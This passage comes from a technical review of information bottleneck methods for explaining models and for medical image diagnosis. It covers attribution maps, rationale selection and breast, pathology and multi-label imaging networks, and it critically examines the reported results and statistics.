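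The narrowing method replaces the separate mixing weights with one number, λ, which multiplies every activation z in a layer, and it lets the noise shrink to zero. As λ falls from 1 to 0, the match between image and text changes, and the method divides that change among the activations. The score of location i is

Aᵢ = Σ_c z_ic ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂z̃_ic] dλ,

where c runs over the channels, z̃ = λz is the scaled activation and S is the cosine similarity. The scores add up to the difference between the similarity with the layer fully open and with the layer closed. If that difference is 0.25, for instance, the dog could score +0.30 and the cat −0.05. There is no β to set, and repeated runs give the same map.

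Without noise, the method loses its link to information, because scaling activations down no longer removes any information. Zhu and colleagues argue that a smaller λ still means less information, but their proof concerns an upper bound, which becomes infinite for every λ above 0 as the noise vanishes. The method then reduces to the formula of integrated gradients, an established attribution method, applied to a hidden layer. Its scores are not in bits, and a score of zero no longer shows that the model can do without a region, because positive and negative contributions from different channels may have cancelled.

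Zhu and colleagues tested how much the match worsens when only the high-scoring parts remain. The results on ImageNet photographs compare as follows.

| Measure | M2IB | Narrowing method | RISE, which uses random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of match, image map (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Cases where the match improved, image map | 49.4% | 53.1% | 54.0% |
| Loss of match, text map (lower is better) | 2.60 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
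| Maps per second | 0.80 | 2.45 | 0.11 |

The narrowing method is usually better than M2IB and about three times as fast, but it isn't best on every measure, and someone still has to choose a layer. Of the three layers tested on these photographs, the image map did best at layer 3, while the text map did far better at layer 9. The text maps also got worse on all three datasets as the number of steps used to approximate the integral rose from 5 to 20, although extra steps should make the scores more accurate. None of the datasets was medical, so the method's value for radiology is untested here.

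### Selecting parts of the input

A map from a hidden layer shows only roughly which pixels matter. The alternative is to hide parts of the input itself. One network, the explainer, selects which words, sentences or patches to keep, and a second network makes a prediction from those parts alone.

Choosing is a yes-or-no step, so a small change in the explainer's weights usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation gets round this. To pick one of several words with probabilities p_j, the computer draws a random number u_j between 0 and 1 for each word, computes g_j = −ln(−ln u_j), and takes the word with the largest ln p_j + g_j. This selects each word with exactly its probability p_j. The relaxation then replaces "take the largest" with a softmax, which gives every word a weight:

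c_j = exp[(ln p_j + g_j)/τ] / Σᵢ exp[(ln p_i + g_i)/τ].

The temperature τ controls how close this is to a real choice. Suppose that "irregular", "mass" and "left" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the random draws are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. "Mass" then has the largest weight. The three weights are about 0.41, 0.48 and 0.12 at τ = 1, and 0.16, 0.84 and 0.00 at τ = 0.1. They change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can reach the explainer just as they reach VIB's Gaussian encoder.

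*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses this relaxation to explain models that are already trained. Its method, VIBI, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. An explainer selects k parts of the input, and an approximator is trained to reproduce the model's output from them. During training, VIBI selects parts by drawing k times and giving each part the largest weight it received. After training, it keeps the k most probable parts and sets the rest to zero.

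One of the explained models classified film reviews as positive or negative. The approximator matched the model's classification on 65.7% of reviews when given five words from each, and on 73.1% when given one whole sentence. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, it matched on 77.5% of images with four patches of 16 pixels each, and on 93.3% with ten patches.

With the softened weights used in training, the result for four patches was 94.8%. The small weights on unselected patches evidently let much of the digit through, so only the results with strict selection show what the explanation contains. In those results, compression helped with the digits, as L2X, a similar method without the compression term, reached only 65.0% with four patches. On film reviews, VIBI led by at most about three points and lost one comparison by 3.4.

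The selections helped people less than one might expect from these numbers. Bang and colleagues showed online workers five words from each review and asked whether the review was positive, negative or neutral. The workers matched the model's prediction 44.7% of the time with VIBI, 35.6% with L2X and 33.8% with LIME, another widely used method. VIBI did best, but someone guessing only between positive and negative would match the model about half the time. Sixteen graduate students also rated explanations of the digits on a scale from 0 to 5. VIBI averaged 3.53, and a simple gradient map averaged 3.45.

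VIBI's most practical result comes from immunology. Bang and colleagues trained a model to predict which T-cell receptors bind to which protein fragments, which matters for cancer treatment. The model found 79% of the true bindings in the database used to train it but only 40% in another. They then checked whether VIBI highlighted the same amino acids in a new receptor as in a known receptor that binds the same fragment. The model's predictions were significantly better where the explanations matched. Explanations may match partly because the new receptor resembles one in the training data, but comparing them still helped identify which predictions to distrust.

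### How much to keep

Paranjape and colleagues apply the mask during training instead, and predict from the selected sentences. Each sentence has a probability θ of selection, and the loss compares it with a fixed target π through

θ ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) ln[(1 − θ)/(1 − π)].

With a target of π = 0.2, raising a sentence's probability to 0.9 adds a penalty of 1.15 nats, lowering it to 0.01 adds 0.18, and leaving it at 0.2 adds none. The penalty is therefore largest when the explainer keeps a sentence.

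This penalty measures how much the *choice* of sentences depends on the text, not how much text gets through. As Paranjape and colleagues point out, a mask that always keeps everything carries no information about the input but lets the whole document through. The low target makes the explanation short. They set the target from the share of text that human annotators marked as relevant, or tuned it by trial.

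Their method came close to its targets. When the target was 20% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, it kept 22% of the sentences, while a method that penalised the number of selected sentences kept only 4%. The next table compares its scores, out of 100, with those of a model that read the full text.

| Task | Target share of sentences | Full text | Selected sentences | Overlap with human selections |
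|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking factual claims | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 45.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 24.3 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 39.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 16.5 |
| Results of medical trials | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 10.0 |

The selection lowered every score by 0.4 to 7 points, but on all five tasks the bottleneck did better than penalising the number of sentences. When Paranjape and colleagues also trained on human selections for a quarter of the examples, the fact-checking score rose to 88.8 and the overlap to 66.6. The medical task barely improved, with a score of 46.7 and an overlap of 13.3. An earlier step had shortened the articles, and only 51.8% of the shortened passages still contained the evidence people had marked.

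Stronger compression can make an explanation harder for people to use, even if the model predicts well from it. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tested this by showing people different proportions of film reviews and asking them to guess the model's verdict. With the 10% that the model selected, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen words. Their accuracy began to level off only when they saw around 40% of the text.

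### Explaining a finished model and training one that explains itself

VIBI and the method of Paranjape and colleagues both produce a list of selected parts, but the lists support different conclusions. VIBI selects the parts that the *approximator* uses to imitate the original model. If the approximator agrees with that model on 65.7% of reviews, the selected words lead to a different verdict from the one they are supposed to explain on about a third of them. Even when the two agree, the original model may have relied on other words. But VIBI doesn't change the original model or its accuracy, and it works when a hospital has bought a system and can't see inside it.

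In a built-in design, the predictor receives only the selected text. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes this as a guarantee that the selected features are the ones used for the prediction. The guarantee is useful when the model is wrong. One model trained by Paranjape and colleagues accepted the claim that "unforced" labour is a reason for human trafficking, and the evidence it selected was a passage about *forced* labour. A reader can see that the model probably made the mistake of matching similar words.

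The guarantee applies only to the predictor. The explainer reads the whole input, so why it chose those sentences remains hidden. The selection also doesn't have to include everything relevant. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) distinguishes sufficiency, where the selected words are enough for the correct prediction, from comprehensiveness, where nobody could infer the label from the words left out. A compression penalty favours sufficiency but works against comprehensiveness when evidence is repeated. Some methods enforce comprehensiveness by training another predictor on the leftover words and rewarding the explainer for making it fail.

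Built-in selection is also harder to train. The explainer learns what matters only from the predictor's success, and the predictor receives only what the explainer selects, so early mistakes in one can cause mistakes in the other. *Learn from A Rationalist* therefore uses a teacher model to help train the pair, and gradually lowers the Gumbel-softmax temperature to turn soft choices into firm ones.

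When noise is added to a feature map, what the measured bits describe also depends on whether the model was trained with that noise. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* argues that a bottleneck added after training tests a model under conditions it was never optimised for, which raises doubts about whether the explanation is faithful. A model trained with the noise has adapted to it, so the measured information is an upper bound on what the model uses in normal operation.

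### A separate bottleneck for each feature

Medical records suit a third design, because each input already has a name. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, give every feature xᵢ its own noisy encoder and code zᵢ. A predictor then combines the codes in any way it likes. The loss for one patient is

−log q(y|z₁,…,z_n) + β Σᵢ KL(p(zᵢ|xᵢ)‖r(zᵢ)).

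A feature's average KL term is an upper bound on how much information about it reaches the predictor. Since the encoders work separately, no feature can pass through another's channel. If the term for heart rate is zero, heart rate doesn't influence the prediction. This guarantee is stronger than the one for a region of a feature map, because it holds for the model as it normally runs and for all patients.

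Murphy and Bassett start with β close to zero and raise it during a single training run. As β rises, the model discards information from different features at different rates, which shows what it keeps when limited to a few bits. Their example is a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 12 facts about the date, time and weather.

- With 2 bits in total, the model mainly separated commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. It also distinguished hot from cold to some extent.
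- With 4 bits, it added whether the day was a working day and told the morning commute from the evening one. It then predicted about as well as models that simply add up the effects of separate features.
- With 8 to 16 bits, it used almost everything about the hour, resolved temperature more finely and separated winter from the other seasons.

Murphy and Bassett compare the distributions of codes for every pair of a feature's values to see which values the code separates. An overlap of 1 between two distributions means the predictor can't distinguish the two values, and 0 means it always can. In a medical model, this comparison could show whether the code for age separates 50 from 70 but not 50 from 55.

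They also used the method on intensive-care data, using 17 measurements to predict deaths. The AUC was 0.849, against 0.846 for the best alternative, a difference well within the variation between runs. Unlike the bicycle model, this one needed information from many features at once. On a second intensive-care dataset the AUC was 0.802, behind the best alternative at 0.828, so the added interpretability can come with worse predictions.

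Murphy and Bassett warn that the results are easy to overinterpret. The bits show which distinctions reach the predictor but not how it uses them, so they can't establish that a rise in blood pressure raises the predicted risk. A measurement with a low score may also still be medically important. If two blood tests carry the same information, the loss penalizes the bits used for both, so the model can use fewer bits by dropping one.

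Images are harder to divide in this way, because a single pixel has little meaning by itself. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* instead limits how much information passes between image patches. In a vision transformer, attention heads carry information between patches, and the method puts a bottleneck after each of the model's 36 heads. A model whose patches exchanged no information sorted photographs into 100 classes with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary transformer. Allowing about one nat of information for every ten patches added one or two percentage points, and allowing about one nat per patch added roughly two more.

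When patches exchanged no information, those from a single image often predicted more than 50 different classes, and their predictions agreed more as β fell. Even with β at zero, accuracy was up to about one point lower than the ordinary transformer's, probably because the bottleneck layers themselves slightly reduce it. On a breast scan, the design could measure how much a diagnosis depends on combining distant parts of the image. It would not show what the network recognised within a patch, because the bottleneck does not restrict processing there.

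## Classifying and segmenting breast tumours together

MIB-Net, a breast-imaging system by Wang and colleagues, combines an information bottleneck, a second task and a built-in explanation in one network. Diagnosis and segmentation also guide each other during training, which does not happen when tasks only share layers.

MIB-Net applies the information bottleneck objective to the class label alone, with no prediction term for the outline. The segmentation branch must therefore get the tumour's position and shape from elsewhere, such as layers before the bottleneck.

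MIB-Net trains with its bottleneck in place, so if the scores in its contribution map measure bits, as in Schulz and colleagues' noise-based method, they describe the network as it normally runs. But a high score on a tumour's border wouldn't show whether the network responded to an irregular edge or to a bright rim.

Wang and colleagues call the link between the tasks "dual prior knowledge guidance". *CTG-Net*, a 2022 paper on a similar network for breast ultrasound, explains why guidance might work in both directions. An outline shows the classifier where the lesion is, so it can ignore misleading tissue elsewhere. The classifier's activation map also highlights the regions that matter for the diagnosis, which gives the segmentation branch a rough location to refine.

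Guidance could also weaken the explanation. If features from the segmentation branch reach the classifier without passing through the bottleneck, the information penalty doesn't apply to them. The map could then give a low score to a region that still influenced the diagnosis through the outline.

MIB-Net beat competing models on three datasets, each from a different type of imaging. Wang and colleagues also report that classification and segmentation improved each other during training. The paper's abstract and highlights give no figures for these gains.

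### An ablation that would separate the causes

MIB-Net's accuracy could come from any of its parts. The bottleneck might reduce overfitting, the outlines might help the shared layers learn the appearance of lesions, and the guidance might keep the classifier focused on the lesion. Comparing MIB-Net with other published models can't separate these effects, because those models also differ in design and size. An ablation can help by removing parts of the system to measure what each contributes.

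Six versions of the network would be enough for classification. Guidance requires both tasks, so there are three arrangements to train:

- classification alone
- classification and segmentation, without guidance
- classification and segmentation, with guidance.

Each arrangement needs one version with the chosen compression weight β and one with β = 0, both with the same noisy layer. Comparing the two versions of an arrangement isolates the effect of the information penalty, while comparing arrangements at the same β isolates the effect of the second task or the guidance. A seventh network that only segments would show whether adding the diagnosis task improves the outline. Every network should be trained from several random starts, since the differences may be small.

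Comparing the same six versions could test the explanation. If maps from the β = 0 versions did equally well in tests of how faithfully they reflect the model's behaviour, the penalty would not have improved interpretability.

### Bottleneck networks that only classify

Yuanjie Zheng, a co-author of the MIB-Net paper, also worked on two bottleneck networks for contrast-enhanced mammography. In this technique, the patient receives an injection of an iodine-based contrast agent before the X-rays. The scanner images each breast from two angles, at a low and a high X-ray energy. This produces four images per breast, two from each angle: a low-energy image, which resembles an ordinary mammogram, and a subtracted image, which shows where the agent has collected, for example in a tumour's abnormal blood vessels.

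Song, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-feature deep information bottleneck network for breast cancer classification*, describe their work as the first deep-learning study to classify breast cancer with an information bottleneck. Their network is designed to learn a concise code of the four images and extract features that they share. They used a private dataset of 760 images, eight from each of 95 patients, and a public dataset. They report that the bottleneck improved on their base models and that a version with two bottleneck losses performed even better.

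Song and colleagues counted each patient as two cases, one per breast. Unless both cases are in the same data split, a network can be trained on one breast and tested on the other. The two cases come from the same patient, scanner and examination, so the test would be easier than one on new patients.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Features and Information Bottleneck-Based Multi-Input Network for Breast Cancer Classification*, give each of the four images x₁ to x₄ its own noisy code zⱼ and combine the codes into a joint code z. Written as a quantity to minimise, their bottleneck loss is

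−log q(y|z) + Σⱼ λⱼ KL(p(zⱼ|xⱼ)‖rⱼ(zⱼ)),

where λⱼ is the compression weight for image j. They add this to an ordinary cross-entropy loss. The training details give the batch size and learning rate but no values for λⱼ, so the strength of the compression is unknown.

Li and colleagues say that the method maximises the information common to the four images, but the loss does not reward this directly. A feature visible in all four images incurs the penalty four times if every code keeps it, but only once if a single code does. The penalty therefore favours removing duplicates, although a radiologist may trust a finding because the images agree on it.

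The dataset covered one breast from each of 122 patients, 64 with benign and 58 with malignant masses. Li and colleagues started from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and added the bottleneck and an attention module that preserves positions along rows and columns. Below, sensitivity is the share of malignant cases the network classifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for benign cases.

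| Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| With attention | 86.2% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| With bottleneck | 86.1% | 88.1% | 85.5% |
| With both | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.0% |

The bottleneck added 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on its own and 1.9 points when added to the attention module. This would suggest that the two work better together, but the attention row must contain an error. Its accuracy of 86.2% is higher than both its sensitivity and its specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two.

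The test set is also very small, with 10% of the data, or about 12 patients and 49 images, so each image accounts for about 2 points. Differences as small as 0.4 points probably appear because Li and colleagues evaluated on an augmented dataset, which includes shifted, rotated and flipped copies of the images but no additional patients. The results are therefore compatible with the bottleneck helping or having no effect.

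In *Multi-scale information bottleneck with confidence-weighted decision fusion*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a newer ultrasound network and use far more data, with images from 1,064 patients. They kept each patient's images together when splitting the data. The network processes each image at three resolutions. At each resolution, a module multiplies every channel by a learned number between 0 and 1, which can suppress channels dominated by background tissue or scanner noise. Accuracy was 93.4% with these modules and 91.9% without them.

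It is doubtful whether this gain comes from an information bottleneck. The codes contain no random noise, so the KL term does not bound the information in them. Liu and colleagues describe the term as a surrogate that encourages compact features. The ablation removes the channel weighting together with the penalty, so the gain may come from the weighting, an established technique that does not depend on information theory.

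The paper also has a problem with its significance tests. It describes applying Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare paired results, to the scores from five cross-validation folds. An exact two-sided test on five pairs can't give a p-value below 0.0625, yet the reported values range from below 0.001 to 0.034. These tests therefore can't establish the advantage over other classifiers, though it may be real.

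### Joint training on 810 ultrasound images

Testing whether a second task helps does not require an information bottleneck. In *Evaluating multi-task network architectures for simultaneous breast lesion segmentation and classification*, Ferreira, Torres and colleagues (2026) joined the segmentation network SegResNet to the classifier EfficientNet in several ways. They pooled two public ultrasound datasets, BUSI from Cairo and UDIAT from Sabadell in Spain, and left out images without lesions. Of the remaining 810 images, 547 showed benign lesions and 263 showed malignant ones. The test set was a random 10% of these, or 81 images.

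| Design | Correct diagnoses out of 81 | Accuracy | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, one per task | 75 | 92.59% | 0.815 |
| Both networks side by side, with a summed loss | 76 | 93.83% | 0.801 |
| Shared first layers | 74 | 91.36% | 0.806 |
| Segmentation encoder feeds EfficientNet | 78 | 96.30% | 0.812 |
| Segmentation encoder feeds a small classifier | 73 | 90.12% | 0.807 |
| Segmentation decoder and predicted outline feed EfficientNet | 71 | 87.65% | 0.810 |
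| EfficientNet sees only the area around the predicted outline | 66 | 81.48% | 0.733 |

The best joint design classified three more images correctly than EfficientNet alone, but four of the six did worse. Ferreira and colleagues also rebuilt four published joint networks and made a fifth from a transformer, and all five did worse than EfficientNet.

Ferreira and colleagues compared the diagnoses with McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which two models disagree. No joint design differed significantly from EfficientNet, but the test had little chance of detecting an improvement with so few images. EfficientNet made only six errors. If the best design had corrected three of them and made no new ones, the exact two-sided p-value would still have been 0.25. A joint network would have had to correct all six without adding any to bring the p-value below 0.05.

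The paper's discussion acknowledges that the gain was not statistically significant, so its conclusion is misleading when it states that the best design "significantly improved classification results". That design was also the highest scoring of six compared on the same test images, so its score is probably somewhat inflated.

The side-by-side design gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. Its two networks share no layers, so the loss for one task can't change the other network's weights. Its diagnoses still differed from EfficientNet's by one image, and its Dice score was 0.014 below SegResNet's. Those differences must come from randomness in training or from stopping at a different point, and several other gaps in the table are no larger.

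No design improved segmentation. Five had Dice scores statistically indistinguishable from SegResNet's, and the one that cropped the image to the predicted outline did significantly worse. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that outlines help diagnosis more than the reverse, because a class label does not show exactly where an edge runs.

The two designs that gave the classifier a predicted outline made the most diagnostic errors. In an earlier study by the same team, cropping images around the lesion gave the best classification, but people had drawn those outlines. A predicted outline can miss part of the lesion, and the classifier then doesn't receive that part. In the design that also used decoder features, the average Dice score was 0.817 for correctly diagnosed images and 0.766 for misdiagnosed ones. Any two-way guidance carries a similar risk, because it can pass errors between tasks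 as well as useful information.

Duplicate images may have made all of these scores too high. BUSI, which supplied 647 of the 810 images, contains many copies and near-copies. Al Shafi, Zunayed and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 random splits of BUSI in *Adaptive Bidirectional Task Interaction for Joint Segmentation and Classification of Breast Ultrasound*. On average, 32.5% of the test images had a duplicate in the training set. Ferreira and colleagues describe a random split and don't mention grouping duplicates, so their test set probably included some lesions that were also in the training set.

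### Joint training tested at other hospitals

Zhang, Moradi and Saha (2025), in *Externally Validated Multi-Task Learning via Consistency Regularization Using Differentiable BI-RADS Features*, avoided that problem by testing on other hospitals' images. They trained on 214 ultrasound images from Poland, kept 38 for validation, and tested, without further training, on BUSI, UDIAT and a Spanish dataset, BUS-UCLM. The abstract reports significantly better segmentation on all three, which seems to contradict Ferreira and colleagues. However, the improvement is over another joint network, which was worse at segmentation than a network trained for segmentation alone.

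| Test set | Dice, segmentation alone | Dice, plain joint training | Dice, with added loss | AUC, classification alone | AUC, plain joint training | AUC, with added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI, 647 images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| UDIAT, 163 images | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| BUS-UCLM, 117 images | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Plain joint training lowered the Dice score by 0.09 to 0.19, even though segmentation had nine times the weight of classification in the loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to destructive interference, in which the two tasks pull the shared parameters in conflicting directions. But joint training raised the AUC on all three external datasets. As in Ferreira and colleagues' study, it helped diagnosis more than segmentation.

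The added loss repairs the damage by tying the diagnosis to the outline. It uses four properties inspired by BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary that radiologists use for breast images:

- area A, the fraction of the image that the predicted lesion covers
- boundary roughness R, which rises with the length of the edge relative to the lesion's size
- compactness C, equal to 4π × area / perimeter², which is 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square
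- texture T, the variation in brightness inside the lesion.

After scaling each property to between 0 and 1, the network computes a malignancy score from the outline:

φ = w_A A + w_R R + w_C (1 − C) + w_T T.

The weights sum to 1. They start at 0.15, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.25 and change during training. The loss adds α(p̂ − φ)², where p̂ is the classifier's probability of malignancy and α sets the strength of the link. For example, a lesion with A = 0.1, R = 0.6, C = 0.5 and T = 0.4 has φ = 0.45 at the starting weights. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.20, and at α = 0.17 the penalty is 0.034.

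The network can reduce this penalty by changing either the diagnosis or the outline, so each task guides the other. A radiologist could inspect this guidance because all four properties have names. But φ doesn't explain the diagnosis, because the classifier never receives φ and can reach the same probability in other ways. The penalty could also make an outline more irregular to match a mistaken diagnosis of cancer.

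The added loss raised Dice scores by 0.10 to 0.22 over plain joint training (p < 0.001). The gains over segmentation alone were 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and Zhang and colleagues report no significance test for them. The study therefore provides good evidence that linking the tasks can undo harm from joint training, but much weaker evidence that adding classification improves segmentation.

The classification results seem unstable. Zhang and colleagues report an AUC on UDIAT of 0.74 with α = 0.17 but only 0.59 with α = 0.18, which is below the 0.62 for classification alone. Such a small change in α should hardly matter, so much of the difference probably comes from chance in training. Repeated runs at each setting would show how much.

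### Measuring guidance by itself

Al Shafi and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of guidance. They kept duplicate images together when splitting BUSI and trained each version of their network three times. The basic version has a shared encoder with a branch for each task. The guided version also exchanges features between the branches at four decoder levels.

In one direction, the exchange summarises the segmentation features and adds the summary to the classifier's features. In the other, the classifier's features amplify some segmentation channels by up to 70%. Each channel's amplification is uniform across the image, so the classifier can change how strongly the segmentation features are weighted but can't directly indicate where the lesion is. A small extra network divides the exchange between the two directions for each image.

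The team measured segmentation by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. For a single pair of outlines, a Dice score of 0.8 corresponds to an IoU of 0.67. The exchange improved both tasks, with or without extra layers that process the image at several scales.

| Version | IoU | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Basic joint network | 68.2% | 0.883 |
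| With exchange | 70.2% | 0.909 |
| With multi-scale layers | 69.9% | 0.901 |
| With both | 72.9% | 0.926 |

The exchange accounts for only 1.5% of the network's parameters, so extra size is unlikely to explain the gain. The main uncertainty comes from the test set, which has 94 images with lesions. When Al Shafi and colleagues compared their network with its closest competitor on these images, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in IoU ran from −0.8 to 4.3 points. They give no interval for the gain from the exchange itself, but a gain of 2 or 3 points is small enough that the choice of test images could affect it.

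The ablation also has no version trained for a single task. It shows that guidance probably improves a joint network, but not that the guided network outperforms two separate networks of the same design. Guidance is a plausible source of MIB-Net's reported segmentation gains, since joint training alone brought none in the other two studies and MIB-Net's bottleneck has no term for the tumour's outline.

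## Bottlenecks in slide, scan and multi-source diagnosis

MIB-Net gives one diagnosis for an image small enough for a network to process whole. Pathology slides are far too large for that, a photograph of a retina can show several diseases at once, and a hospital may hold scans, blood tests and genetic data on the same patient. Researchers have built information bottleneck networks for each of these situations.

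### Choosing patches from a pathology slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A scanner can turn a slice into an image of a billion pixels or more. Software cuts the image into small patches, often more than 10,000, but usually the only label is the diagnosis for the whole slide. Training an encoder on all the patches at once takes too much memory, so most methods pass them through a fixed encoder and train only a small classifier that combines the resulting codes. The encoder has often been trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and because it stays fixed, it doesn't learn what tumour tissue looks like.

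Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Task-specific Fine-tuning via Variational Information Bottleneck*, use a bottleneck to shorten the list of patches. Their network gives each patch a probability of selection and draws a yes-or-no mask m from these probabilities. The loss is

−log q(y|m ⊙ x) + β KL(p(m|x)‖r(m)),

where ⊙ multiplies each patch's code by its mask value, and r(m) selects every patch with the same fixed probability. Paranjape and colleagues use this penalty to pick sentences. Training then has three stages:

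1. Keep the encoder fixed, and train the mask and a slide classifier with this loss.
2. Take the 512 patches with the highest selection probabilities, and train the encoder and classifier on them together, using the slide's label.
3. Pass all the patches through the improved encoder, and train a new slide classifier on their codes.

The last stage is a safeguard, because some slides contain only a few tumour patches and a mask based on the original codes can miss them all.

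Li and colleagues used three sets of slides. Camelyon-16 has 400 slides of lymph nodes, used to detect breast cancer that has spread there. TCGA-BRCA has 1,038 slides of ductal and lobular breast tumours. A private set has 1,393 slides of cervical cells in four classes. The table gives the AUC of four slide classifiers, each with the fixed ImageNet encoder and with the tuned one. Max-pooling, the simplest of the four, keeps only the highest value of each feature across all patches.

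| Slide classifier | Lymph nodes, fixed | Lymph nodes, tuned | Breast, fixed | Breast, tuned | Cervix, fixed | Cervix, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM-SB | 0.875 | 0.956 | 0.879 | 0.935 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| TransMIL | 0.883 | 0.967 | 0.889 | 0.945 | 0.850 | 0.918 |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.895 | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.922 |
| Max-pooling | 0.824 | 0.969 | 0.826 | 0.948 | 0.893 | 0.912 |

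Tuning helped every classifier on every dataset. Without using expert labels for individual patches, it closed much of the gap with an encoder trained on such labels, which gave an AUC of 0.992 for lymph nodes and 0.942 for cervical cells. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, also improved. For DTFD-MIL on cervical cells, it rose from 0.569 to 0.723, compared with 0.741 for the encoder trained on labelled patches. Max-pooling had the highest AUC on lymph nodes after tuning, which suggests that the encoder had been the weak part.

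Li and colleagues also measured how well clusters of patch codes matched the true classes, using a v-score that runs from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | V-score |
|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.285 |
| Trained without labels (self-supervised) | 0.394 |
| Tuned on patches chosen by the bottleneck | 0.538 |
| Trained on labelled patches | 0.745 |

The tuned encoder separates the classes better than the two encoders that were not trained on diagnoses. Any training on diagnoses would probably improve the separation to some extent, and the comparison doesn't include an encoder tuned without a bottleneck.

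The choice of patches matters. On lymph nodes, CLAM-SB's AUC was 0.865 after the first stage, 0.944 after the second and 0.956 after the third. When the team tuned on 512 random patches instead, the AUC was 0.731, presumably because many random selections from a cancerous slide contain no tumour. A harder test would be to tune on the patches that CLAM-SB's own attention weights rank highest, which would require no bottleneck.

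On 150 extra slides from Camelyon-17, a related collection from five medical centres, tuning raised CLAM-SB's AUC only from 0.702 to 0.725, still far below the 0.956 on the original test set. Li and colleagues link this kind of gain to data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which is practical only when the encoder is being trained. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that compression helps.

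An ImageNet encoder is also a weaker starting point than researchers would choose now. Kumar, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *Single GPU Task Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models for Whole Slide Image*, adapt large models pretrained for pathology to slide labels. In Li and colleagues' results on breast slides, tuning raised the AUC by 0.056 with the ImageNet encoder but by 0.044 with a self-supervised one, so the benefit may shrink further as the starting encoder improves.

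### Several diseases in one image

A network that looks for several diseases in one image has to connect each disease with the right part of the image. Many such networks use attention, a set of weights that determines how much each patch counts. Attention can give high weight to a shortcut, such as the lighting in a colonoscopy, or to normal anatomy that doesn't help identify the disease.

Cui, Li and colleagues, in *Information Bottleneck-based Causal Attention for Multi-label Medical Image Recognition*, a paper from the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, try to remove both. Their network, IBCA, computes an attention map for each disease. With A for the attention maps, its bottleneck objective is to minimise

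−I(Z;Y) + β I(Z;A,X).

IBCA describes each disease's attention by a Gaussian with its own mean and spread. Cui and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians because, they argue, a single standard normal prior makes the diseases' attention patterns hard to tell apart. But their KL term compares every disease's Gaussian with the same standard normal, so it still pulls them all towards one another. The paper's formula for this term also has log σ where it should have log σ², which may only be a misprint. As printed, the formula gives about −0.08 at a mean of 0 and σ = 0.7, although a KL divergence can't be negative.

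The causal part addresses shortcuts. In causal inference, a confounder is a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its effect, and so creates a misleading association between them. If researchers can observe the confounder, they can correct for it by averaging over its possible values. IBCA can't observe it, so it treats the transformer's attention heads as samples and gives them equal weight. A further loss makes each head's map resemble the map from the bottleneck:

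1 − cosine similarity(bottleneck map, head's map).

Averaging can dilute a shortcut that only a few heads have learned, but not one that every head relies on, such as a lighting cue.

Cui and colleagues tested IBCA on 2,208 retinal images with 20 labels (MuReD) and 3,865 colonoscopy images with four types of lesion (Endo), using a tenth of each for testing. The main measure was mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the model ranks images that show a disease above those that don't. Mean recall is the share of true cases detected, averaged over diseases. The "basic" version omits the bottleneck, the mixture of Gaussians and the loss that aligns the heads.

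| Version | Retina, mAP | Retina, mean recall | Colon, mAP | Colon, mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival on each measure | 68.41 | 61.32 | 74.96 | 64.71 |
| Basic | 72.81 | 59.26 | 75.34 | 63.00 |
| Bottleneck with one Gaussian | 73.28 | 66.11 | 76.14 | 63.65 |
| Bottleneck with a mixture | 72.59 | 65.11 | 76.38 | 65.70 |
| Full IBCA | 73.43 | 66.74 | 76.38 | 66.18 |

IBCA's mAP was 5.02 points higher than the best rival's on the retinal data and 1.42 points higher on the colon data. The basic version, without the bottleneck and the causal part, was already 4.40 points ahead on the retinal data, so those two parts together added only 0.62. That gain could easily be chance, because the retinal test set has about 220 images for 20 labels and Cui and colleagues report no repeated runs. On the colon data, the two parts contributed 1.04 of the 1.42 points.

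Recall on retinal images improved much more, by 6.85 points, when the single-Gaussian bottleneck was added, but overall F1 fell from 68.77 to 67.36. Flagging more diseases catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, so the bottleneck may mainly have made the network more likely to predict disease.

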